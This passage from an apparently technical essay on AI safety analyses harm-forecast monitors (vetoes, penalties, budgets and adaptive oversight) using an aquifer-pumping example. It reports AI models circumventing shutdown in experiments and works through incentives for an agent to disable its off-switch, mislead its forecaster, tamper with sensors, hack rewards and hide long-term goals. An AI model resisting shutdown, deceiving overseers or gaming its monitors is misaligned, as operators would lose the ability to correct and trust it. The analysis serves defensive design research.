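These tests do not show that the predicted harms would happen. For the 100 prompts, a language model drafted possible long-term consequences, and human annotators decided which were plausible. Sun and colleagues also tried a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The original answer explained how to cheat the test, while the revised one warned of legal and reputational damage. However, a model could still recognise such a famous case with the company's name removed.

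The method doesn't assign numerical probabilities to its chains of events. Of the errors the researchers found, 71.6% were inconsistencies of cause and effect. Some accurate forecasts also failed to prevent harmful advice. In one case, the simulator correctly described who would suffer from a planned robbery, but the revised answer urged the user to reconsider and then gave the requested advice anyway.

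Sun and colleagues also trained a model on the revised answers so that it could answer without the simulator. This saves time, but it builds the long-range judgement into the model that chooses the answer. A designer who wants to keep the forecast separate from that model would have to skip this training.

### Many small steps below the threshold

A threshold can fail when each action adds only a little harm. Suppose a veto blocks any action that adds more than 1 to the predicted salt damage, and the forecast assumes high pumping from tomorrow on. In the earlier calculation with this forecast, a day of high pumping never added more than 0.99. The veto therefore allows all 60 days of high pumping, and the aquifer turns salty.

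One remedy is to apply the threshold to the total predicted damage. With a threshold of 73.5, the veto would block high pumping once 30 days were left, because the forecast would be 74.0. It would still allow low pumping, with a forecast of 73.2, so the agent would hold the stock steady from then on. But the two forecasts differ by only 1%, and an error of 5% could make the veto block both rates or neither.

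Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard for software agents with a similar problem. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. DreamGuard keeps a compact memory of the run and gives each proposed action two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up. It also keeps two running averages of the second score:

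long average = β × (previous long average) + (1 − β) × (new score)

recent average = mean of the last few scores

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the past. The program combines both averages and the immediate-danger score into an overall risk. It pauses the run if the overall risk is high and blocks the action if the immediate-danger score is high. In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long-horizon runs. In a separate test with agents running live, it had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of task performance.

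The averages make weak, persistent evidence easier to detect, but they do not add it up. If every step scores 0.1, both averages settle at 0.1, however many steps the agent takes. The score itself has to rise as the danger grows, so the forecaster must remember enough of the earlier steps.

A running total would catch the accumulation if no one resets it too soon. Suppose a rule allows the stock to fall by at most 300 units and restarts the count every 30 days. High pumping would use exactly 300 units in each period, so the agent could follow the rule and still bring the stock down to 400 units on day 60. Counting each agent separately leaves a similar gap. Even a total that never resets gives the selector no reason to save water before the limit is reached, whereas a penalty could apply from the first unit. An agent with γ = 0.8 would pump high until the veto stopped it, leaving only the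 designer's safety margin for a drought.

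## Using a harm forecast as a penalty or a budget

Penalties and budgets can let a forecast influence an agent's choices before the predicted harm reaches a veto's threshold. With a penalty, the designer chooses how much each unit of predicted harm counts against the agent's reward, and the agent weighs the two. With a budget, the designer sets a limit on total harm, and a training program adjusts the penalty to keep the agent within that limit.

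### Charging the agent for predicted harm

Under a penalty, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) − λ × H(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the short-run reward the selector would use without the forecast, H(s, a) is the harm estimate, and λ is the penalty per unit of predicted harm. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the forecast. At λ = 2 it accepts one more unit of predicted harm only if the short-run reward rises by more than 2.

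The harm estimate can have a longer horizon than the reward. In the original groundwater example, the agent picks one pumping rate and keeps it. If the designer discounts both income and harm at γ = 0.8, λ must exceed 32,000 to change the agent's choice. With γ = 0.99 for the harm estimate alone, a λ of 0.1 is enough, and the agent still gives almost no weight to income more than a few weeks away.

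The designer has to choose the penalty weight λ, which means deciding how much income a unit of harm is worth. A limit on harm can be easier to state. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a heating system, where it is simpler to require a comfortable temperature and minimise energy use than to combine comfort and energy in one reward.

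### Setting a budget for harm

Researchers call a problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for a policy that will

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

The harm on step t is c_t, the discount factor for harm is γ_c, and the budget is d. The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a price, using the Lagrangian:

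L = discounted reward − λ × (discounted harm − d)

In this formula, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which one learned value function forecasts reward and another forecasts harm. If the policy exceeds its harm budget, the training program raises λ, which increases the penalty for each unit of harm. If the policy stays under budget, the program lowers λ, though never below 0.

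Even the right penalty weight may not keep the agent within its budget. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that several policies can be equally good at that weight, including some that exceed the budget. The post simulates an agent that must take a lower-reward action at least half the time. The agent settled on taking it half the time only when the program adjusted the weight faster than the policy. When the program adjusted the policy faster, which the post says is the usual choice in papers that use two speeds, the agent kept swinging between always taking the action and never taking it. A pump controller that swung like this could meet its budget on average and still cross the salt line during one of the swings.

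A limit on average harm also allows a policy to take a chance on severe harm. Suppose the designer sets a budget of 10, with γ = 0.8 for income and γ_c = 0.99 for harm. Salt on day 60 would count as 54.7 against this budget. The best policy within the budget pumps high for 59 days. It then has an 18% chance of pumping high once more, which ruins the aquifer, and otherwise pumps low forever. The expected harm is 0.18 × 54.7, or about 10, which uses the whole budget. Eckel and colleagues point out that, in general, such limits treat rare severe harms as equal to frequent mild ones.

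Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that the total harm exceeds the budget. If the designer set the limit at 5%, the agent could let in the salt at most 5% of the time. Their method is stricter than this because it uses only the mean and variance of the harm, so it has to allow for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. In the aquifer example, it would allow only about a 0.17% chance of letting in the salt. They also derive a bound on violations during training, which the ordinary Lagrangian methods lack, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ_c)², so it is loosest for slow harms.

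### Why two discount factors make the best plan change over time

With a single discount factor, the best policy within a budget can be a fixed rule that depends only on the present state, although it may need to randomise. This is not true with two discount factors.

Suppose each day of high pumping immediately does damage of 0.2 to a nearby wetland, and ignore the salt. Let λ be 1. Seen from day 0, high pumping on day t adds income worth 0.8^t and damage worth 0.2 × 0.99^t. The income outweighs the damage for the first eight days, and the damage outweighs the income after that. The best plan is to pump high for eight days and low forever after, even though the ninth day of high pumping would bring the same income and do the same damage as the first.

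An agent that replanned every morning would treat each day as day 0 and never switch to low pumping, much like the hyperbolic agent described earlier. Fedus and colleagues point out that only exponential discounting with a single discount factor avoids this problem. The penalty formula above restarts both discount curves at every step, so it gives the agent a fixed rule, but that rule may differ from the best plan made on day 0.

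Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out much of the theory. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) shows that a problem with several discount factors may have no fixed rule that comes close to the best policy. In *Mixed Criteria*, they explain that adding the date to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. The wetland plan then becomes the fixed rule "pump high if the date is before day 8". Similarly, the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states that a consistent combination needs rewards that depend on more than the present state and action.

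*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews a further result. In problems with finitely many states and actions, every optimal policy must, after some date, also be optimal for the most slowly discounted objective alone. In a harm monitor, that objective is the harm. An agent following an optimal policy would therefore pursue mostly income at first but eventually minimise harm over a long horizon, which could give it a reason to seek control over whatever causes the harm.

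Two discount factors also make the calculations harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's proof that, with many limits that have different discount factors, checking whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in every large case. Simpler cases have workable methods. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimising one cost subject to a limit on another. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, consider only policies that neither change over time nor randomise. That restriction would rule out both the wetland plan and the 18% gamble.

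Many papers avoid these difficulties by using one discount factor for both reward and harm. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* does so explicitly "for simplicity", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same γ in both value functions. Eckel and colleagues define a separate γ_c, but their experimental settings list a single discount factor of 0.99. Sharing a discount factor defeats the purpose of the budget when the agent is short-sighted. If both factors are 0.8, salt on day 60 is discounted so heavily that it fits within almost any budget. Raising both to 0.99 gives the salt more weight, but the agent is then no longer short-sighted.

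### Setting the price from experience

Overman and Bayati designed Calibrated Collective Oversight (May 2026) to adjust λ while the agent is working. A main agent gives each possible action a a score U(s, a) for usefulness. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score the actions, and the designer names a cautious baseline action a₀. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It measures how far the overseers' scores for each action differ from their scores for the baseline: Δ(s, a) = Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |.
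2. It picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a).
3. It observes the loss from that action, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1.
4. It updates the price: λ ← λ + η(loss − α), where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size.

The penalty has the same form as in attainable utility preservation, so an action that the overseers rate as much safer than the baseline also incurs a penalty.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful one, and λ is stable when one step in ten is harmful. The average loss after step t, counting from step 0, is at most

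α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

Here λ₀ is the starting penalty, and λ̄ is a penalty so high that the agent always picks the baseline. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals α plus (λ − λ₀)/(η(t + 1)), where λ is the latest penalty. The penalty can't rise more than one step above λ̄, because at or above λ̄ the agent picks the baseline, which Overman and Bayati assume causes no loss. If λ̄ is 0.9, λ starts at 0 and the target α is 10%, the bound on the average loss is 20% after 100 steps. The bound approaches 10% as the run gets longer, and it holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

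Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. Each game ran ten times for 100 steps:

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
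|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

At the 10% target, the violation rate in the first game fell by about half and reward fell by 9%, a drop within the variation between runs. In the second game, reward fell by 24%. The violation rates were close to their targets in both games, but the games suited the method. The program had an immediate assessment of each action's violations, and it used the same assessments to choose the baseline, so the baseline's loss was 0 by construction.

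A separate test compared an adjustable λ with a fixed one. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, and the seasons repeated every 50 steps. When both versions harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62). In sample runs of 70 steps, it did less harm than the fixed version in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19) and slightly more overall. The loss used by the program recorded whether a step harmed any animals, but not how many.

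### Harms that arrive late or only once

The method learns from losses, so it reacts slowly when losses are slow to appear. If each loss becomes known at most D steps after the action, Overman and Bayati show that the bound increases by D/(t + 1). This extra term eventually vanishes. For the aquifer, with a delay of 60 days, the term alone is 100% on day 59, so the bound guarantees nothing until after that. The term falls to 1% only after 6,000 days, or about 16 years.

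By then the damage would already have happened. If λ starts at 0, nothing raises it in the first 60 days because no loss appears. The basic update rule lowers λ after each harmless day, and a negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the baseline. The designer can stop λ from falling below 0, but the agent would still reach the salt line without incurring a penalty.

A single disaster also barely affects a long-run rate. If salt enters the aquifer once in 20 years of daily decisions, the loss rate is about 0.014%, far below a target of 1%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend using it alongside checks on individual actions.

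A designer could get faster feedback by recording a loss each day the water level falls. But a target of 10% would then allow high pumping on one day in ten, and the aquifer would turn salty after about 600 days even if the agent met the target exactly. Only a target of 0 would protect the aquifer indefinitely, but the agent would then use hardly any of the spare water.

Another option is to use the harm forecast as the loss, without waiting for the outcome. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported loss average out over time. But if the forecast always understated the loss by 0.05, that error would not average out, and the true loss rate could remain 5 percentage points above the target forever.

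### Veto, penalty and advice on the same aquifer

Suppose the selector compares only one day's income, 3 for high pumping and 2 for low, and has a perfect harm forecast at γ = 0.99. If the forecast assumes high pumping from tomorrow on, pumping high today adds only about 0.55 to the predicted damage, as calculated earlier. With a full aquifer, the penalty changes the agent's choice only if λ exceeds 1/0.547, or about 1.83. The difference between the two forecasts grows as the salt gets closer, so a slightly lower price takes effect later:

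| λ | What the agent does | Spare water left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pumps high until the salt enters on day 60 | None |
| 1.2 | Pumps high for 42 days, then low | 180 units |
| 1.5 | Pumps high for 20 days, then low | 400 units |
| 1.9 | Pumps low from the start | 600 units |

The outcome is very sensitive to λ, shifting from ruin to complete restraint as λ rises from 1.0 to 1.9. It also depends on the reference policy. If the forecast assumed that today's pumping rate would continue, the critical λ for a full aquifer would be 0.018, a hundredth as large. A designer who changes the forecaster therefore has to set λ again.

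A 5% error in a forecast of 54.7 is 2.7, about five times the difference between the two actions' forecasts. That difference hardly changes if both forecasts are wrong by the same percentage, but if their errors are independent, chance largely determines which pumping rate the agent picks.

The forecast that assumes low pumping from tomorrow on gives no warning until the last day. With any threshold below 99, a veto based on this forecast lets the agent pump high for 59 days and then blocks it with 10 spare units left. Two days of low pumping without rain would use those up, while the agent with λ = 1.2 could last 36 days. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with filters that step in only near the boundary. If the agent keeps trying to cross it, the filter's interventions become erratic. The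 pump controller would request high pumping every day, since the veto doesn't change its preferences.

The veto does better when the agent has a strong reason to continue. Suppose a heatwave raises the extra income from high pumping from 1 to 3 per day. With a full aquifer and λ = 1.9, the penalty for another day of high pumping is about 1.04, so the agent pumps high, which is reasonable while there is plenty of water. At 410 units the penalty is still only 1.88, because the forecast assumes that the salt would otherwise enter a day later. After 59 heatwave days, the agent would therefore do irreversible damage worth 100 for a gain of 3. The veto would block this whatever the gain. A designer could use a penalty to save water early on and a veto to protect the last of it.

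When the forecast is given as advice, the reader makes this decision. A manager could learn from both forecasts that the salt is 60 days away at the present rate but that low pumping would still prevent it. The manager might also have information that the forecaster lacks, such as that a new reservoir opens next month. But if the reader is a selector with γ = 0.8, a warning 30 days ahead has almost no effect.

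| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Harm that a benefit can justify | Harm that no benefit can justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A threshold, a safe fallback and a forecast that leaves time to act | Steps in too late, or allows many small steps | Ignores it below the threshold and forbids it above | Blocks it if the forecast is right |
| Penalty | A price, and forecasts accurate enough to separate the actions | The price is too low, or errors exceed the difference between actions | Weighs it against the benefit from the first unit | Allows it if the gain is large enough |
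| Budget | A limit, a discount factor for harm, and a safe way to learn the price | Meets the limit on average while risking disaster | Allows it up to the limit | Allows a small chance of it unless the budget is 0 |
| Advice | A reader who understands the warning and can act on it | The reader ignores it, or relies on it too much | Leaves the decision to the reader | Gives no protection if the reader ignores it |

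## When a long-horizon harm estimate brings back power-seeking incentives

A selector that acts on a long-horizon harm estimate takes distant harm into account, even if it still discounts income at γ = 0.8. This can restore the incentive to seek power that the designer tried to remove by shortening the horizon. For example, an agent that expects people to do damage after they switch it off may have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Whether it has such a reason depends on what the forecast covers, which future behaviour the forecast assumes, and how the selector uses the forecast.

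### How patience leads to power-seeking

The best-known formal link between patience and power comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. To calculate it, they consider many possible reward functions R, find the value of the best policy for each, and take the average:

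power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front converts the total to an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

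The theorems are about which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many versions favour each action. If one action offers a copy of every option that another offers, plus some more, it tends to be optimal at any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. But few environments have the exact symmetry this result requires. The results on shutdown apply to many more environments, but they cover only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case γ = 1. In Pac-Man, such an agent would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, because death leads to one final state and survival keeps thousands of others open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate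 resources at others' expense.

A small calculation shows how the discount factor matters. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or walk down a corridor of k squares to nine rooms, where it can stay in whichever room it likes best. Every square and room, and the shutdown state, has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best of nine rooms is worth 0.9 per step on average, against 0.5 for shutdown, and the rooms count with a weight of γ^k. The probability that walking on is optimal is therefore 0.5 + 0.4γ^k:

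| Discount factor | Corridor of 1 square | Corridor of 30 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% |

At γ = 0.8, the agent has almost no reason to avoid shutdown to preserve options 30 steps away, but it still has a strong reason to do so for nearby options.

Saklakov models the decision to resist shutdown directly. The agent earns r per step, and its operators shut it down with probability p on each step. It can instead take control at a one-off cost C, which always succeeds and removes the risk. Its gain from taking control is

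gain = ( γr/(1 − γ) − C ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The part in brackets is what the agent earns after a takeover, and the last term is what it expects to earn under human control. With r = 1, p = 1% and γ = 0.99, these are 99 − C and about 50.3, so the agent takes control if C is less than about 48.7. At γ = 0.8 they are 4 − C and 4.8, so the agent would lose by taking control even if C were 0, because in this model it earns nothing on the step when it takes control.

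If the takeover sacrifices no reward, the gain becomes positive when γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p). That threshold is 0.91 for a 1% risk of shutdown per step but only 0.69 for a 20% risk, so an agent with γ = 0.8 would resist operators who were likely to switch it off soon. If the takeover sacrifices ten steps' reward, the threshold for a 1% risk rises to about 0.975. The model omits the chance that a takeover fails, and including it would raise the thresholds further.

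### Doubts about the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. Power may help an agent achieve many goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare.

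Thorstad also questions the counting of options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then we can predict little about what agents will do from the number of states. The argument from rearranging rewards has a similar weakness. A decent person acts on the values they have, even though most rearrangements of those values would favour some crime.

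*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the same objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. According to the theorem, agents with a high enough γ will probably avoid shutdown in situations their training did not cover. But the theorem assumes that agents are equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Thorstad replies that agents generalise from experience, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

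The experimental evidence is mixed. In a test Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. All these models date from 2025, and the shutdown only interrupted a harmless task.

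These doubts weaken general predictions about AI agents more than they weaken the case for checking a particular harm monitor. The monitor's designer knows which harm it forecasts and can work out whether more control for the agent would reduce that harm. The possibility that agents care about human welfare is not reassuring either if an agent would keep control in order to prevent harm.

### How retraining restores a long horizon

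Suppose a forecaster estimates Q^π(s, a), the long-run total of income minus harm if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. A selector that always picks the action with the highest estimate is following a new policy, π′. In every state,

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π(s))

because π′ picks the best first action available. Using π′ once and then returning to π is therefore at least as good as using π throughout. The same reasoning applies on the next step and every later one, so using π′ throughout is also at least as good. This is one step of policy improvement.

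If the operator then trains the forecaster on the behaviour of π′, the selector can improve on π′ in the same way. Repeating the two stages is a standard algorithm called policy iteration. With accurate estimates and finitely many states and actions, it ends with the best long-horizon policy, even though the selector only compares single actions.

For example, suppose an agent needs three steps to disable its off-switch: getting the operator's password, logging in to the control server, and disabling the switch. Each step costs 1, and the last reduces predicted harm by 20. Ignoring discounting, this is the predicted gain from taking the next step of the scheme:

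| Policy that the forecast assumes | No password yet | Has the password | Logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes any of the steps | −1 | −1 | +19 |
| The agent's policy after one round | −1 | +18 | +19 |
| The agent's policy after two rounds | +17 | +18 | +19 |

After the first round, the agent disables the switch only if it is already logged in. Each further round adds one earlier step to the plan, and after the third round the agent carries out the whole scheme from the start. The forecaster needs data on the intermediate states, which could come from a simulator or from an agent that sometimes acts randomly.

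The recommender system described earlier goes through the same loop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of YouTube in 2016, which chose videos by their predicted effect on how long a user would keep watching in that session. The paper concludes that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest horizon in the measures it optimises, here a whole session. This is a theoretical argument about a simplified system. In practice, poor estimates, changes in users' behaviour, and later filtering of the recommendations could weaken the effect. But if a designer relies on poor estimates to keep the agent short-sighted, improving the forecaster would make the agent more far-sighted.

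A longer horizon can also help. In one of the paper's models, a recommender that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while a longer horizon lets it take the loss of users' trust into account. In another, the recommender gets a reward of -100 the first time it shows a user conspiracy theories and +100 each time after that, because the user has come to like them. The total reward becomes positive only at the third showing, so here the longer horizon creates the incentive to show them. A forecast of lost trust alone could discourage the clickbait without rewarding the recommender for changing what users like.

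### What a fixed reference policy prevents

The process stops after the first round if the operator never updates the reference policy. In the password example, the agent would disable the switch only if someone had left it logged in.

The same limit applies to useful plans. Suppose repairing a leaking well takes three days and saves no water until the work is complete. If the reference policy never makes repairs, the forecast shows no benefit from the first day's work, so the agent never starts. The designer could make the reference policy finish any repair the agent has begun, and the first day's work would then get credit for the water saved. But the designer would have to anticipate each such plan.

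The reference policy must also be safe to improve on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the long-run value of an action under the best possible policy, a myopic agent immediately behaves like the best long-horizon agent. In the password example, if the fixed reference policy already included the scheme, the agent would begin it in the first round.

A frozen policy can cause problems even if it does not scheme. In one experiment, multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task, because the agent learned to pass that model hints. A constant pumping rate would be a safer reference policy because it does not respond to hints.

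### How a harm estimate can reward disabling the off-switch

A fixed reference policy offers no protection when one action is enough to gain control. Suppose the operator has a 20% chance of switching the agent off, after which other people would cause harm of 50. The agent can disable the switch at a cost of 1. Its predicted harm is therefore 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 0 if it disables it. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, and leaving the switch alone as the baseline action, different rules give different choices:

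| Rule | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total predicted harm | −10 | −1 | Disables it |
| Penalty on added harm, with credit for reductions | 0 | +9 | Disables it |
| Penalty on added harm, without credit for reductions | 0 | −1 | Leaves it alone |
| Penalty on any change in predicted harm, up or down | 0 | −11 | Leaves it alone |
| Veto on predicted harm above 5 | Blocked | Allowed | Disables it |

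The penalty on total harm makes the agent disable the switch whenever the chance of shutdown is above 2%. Shortening the selector's horizon would make no difference, because the penalty applies immediately. The veto is worse in that it forces the agent to disable the switch however large the resulting loss. A budget of 5 for expected harm would make the agent disable the switch at least half the time.

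The forecast may even be right that the people who take over would pump the aquifer past the salt line. But the operator might know something that the forecast doesn't account for, such as a fault in the agent. A theorem by Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, agents prevent shutdown whenever they prefer what would happen if they stayed on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing is dangerous, so an agent that learns from the request should expect more harm from staying on. A harm forecaster could also use such requests as evidence, but only if its training data showed what they tend to mean. If it were trained only on water levels, the requests would not affect its forecasts.

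The example suggests two design rules. The first is to give the agent no credit for reducing harm, so that its score is

r(s, a) − λ × max( H(s, a) − H(s, ∅), 0 )

where ∅ is the baseline action, and the baseline leaves the operator's controls intact. The second is always to permit shutdown. A veto or budget must never rule out leaving the switch alone, however much harm the forecaster predicts.

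The rule against credit leaves the agent with no reason to prevent harm from other sources. If a neighbour's tank is leaking into the aquifer and the agent could prevent harm of 50 by closing a valve at a loss of 1, it will do nothing. The forecaster can still warn a person, who can then give the agent the job of closing the valve. The agent also has no reason to undo damage from its own earlier actions, as with the open front door discussed earlier.

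A designer might try to fix this by refunding earlier penalties when the agent repairs its own damage, but the refund could again reward the agent for resisting shutdown. The agent could not gain by causing damage and then repairing it, because the refund would never exceed the penalty. Suppose, however, that the agent opens a valve that only it can close, and harm of 50 will follow if the operator switches the agent off before it closes the valve. With a 20% chance of shutdown, the expected harm is 10, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 when it opens the valve. Disabling the switch would remove that predicted harm, and the agent would get the 10 back.

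Withholding credit also doesn't remove other motives for resisting shutdown. In Saklakov's model, a pump controller with γ = 0.8 that earns 3 a day and faces a 20% daily chance of shutdown would gain about 2.7 by disabling the switch at a cost of 1. A penalty for any increase or decrease in predicted harm would outweigh this gain, but it would also punish the agent for closing the neighbour's valve. The designer could instead remove the income motive by setting the selector's γ to 0.

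### Control incentives in causal diagrams

Causal influence diagrams are a more general way to find such motives. A diagram shows the agent's decision, the things the decision affects and the rewards the agent tries to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects. In a diagram with one decision, the agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward.

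Farquhar and colleagues use this test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, their method of training an agent only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. Their Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive over the state that its action leads to, every later state, and all present and future rewards.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over the state that its action leads to, its immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

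The proof follows the arrows in a causal diagram, where today's action affects the next state and, through it, all later states and rewards. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of those rewards, so every state along the way can affect its objective. For a MONA agent, the later states and rewards are still in the diagram, but no path leads through them to anything the agent is maximising today.

This is a reason for a harm monitor to penalise the agent based on a forecast made at the time of the action, and never to adjust the penalty once the outcome is known. The agent then gains nothing today by arranging tomorrow's water levels or tampering with tomorrow's sensor readings. If the penalty depended on damage measured a year later, the agent could change it by influencing anything that affects that measurement.

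However, the theorem does not rule out a myopic agent having a control incentive over the off-switch. Whether the switch works is part of the state that the action leads to, and a path runs from the action through the switch to the forecast. A penalty on total predicted harm would create the control incentive. Removing credit for reducing harm takes away the reward for disabling the switch. The diagram also covers only one decision with a fixed forecast, so it does not show what happens when the operator keeps retraining the forecaster.

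Strictly, the theorem also requires a hard cut-off. At γ = 0.8, a reward 60 steps away still has a weight of about 0.0000015, so a path to it remains, though its effect is usually negligible. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant that counts rewards only for a set number of steps. But if it counts more than one step, rewards for later actions also affect how the agent learns to act now. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict, though probably less harmful than if the agent optimised over the full horizon.

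An agent can also affect something without having a control incentive over it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of an agent that earns reward only for acting randomly. It has no incentive to change people's preferences, but its actions may change them anyway. Similarly, a fully myopic pump controller has no control incentive over next month's salt, but it can still let the salt in.

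### Misleading the forecaster

Even a fully myopic agent has an incentive to influence today's harm estimate. For example, a pump controller that writes the daily report could understate the fall in the water level, or it could draw water from the wells furthest from the sensors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with approval in MONA, where an agent could gain by making a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

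Farquhar and colleagues reply that a trick completed in one step is often easier to detect and prevent than a scheme spread over many. This depends on the size of the step, so they recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in one. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for highly capable agents. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make one-step tricks more likely. A harm forecaster would therefore be safer if it relied on instruments that the agent cannot alter and ignored the agent's account.

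A better forecaster does not necessarily solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Traders might notice that the agent is cheating and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. Similarly, if traders bet on how much salt the sensors will record and expect the agent to tamper with them, they will correctly predict low readings even though the aquifer is saltier than those readings indicate.

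### Long-term goals from short-horizon training

An agent trained on short-term rewards may still develop long-term goals. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training might produce a model that learns to do its own optimisation as it runs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not rule out multi-step schemes. For example, if developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

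Farquhar and colleagues reply that MONA training gives an agent no reason to learn such schemes, which earn no extra reward and probably have downsides. An agent could still learn the first part of a long scheme because that part happened to earn immediate reward. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for long schemes. But the downsides discourage only schemes that the agent attempts during training. If a model already had a long-term goal and waited until deployment to act on it, training would give it no reason to change.

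Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that the trained agent has a high γ, so it does not apply if short-horizon training reliably produces short-horizon goals. If that training sometimes produces long-term goals, the selector may have an incentive to stay in operation regardless of the harm estimate. A designer could look for such goals by testing whether the agent gives up a small immediate reward to prevent a shutdown many steps later.

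Some researchers try to directly remove an agent's preference for staying on. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds to be neutral about how long a run lasts. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing almost at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that such agents can give up a lot of value. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. A neutral agent in the off-switch example would not prefer to stay on, even to prevent the harm of 50.

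## Training experiments with far-sighted approval and short-horizon optimisation

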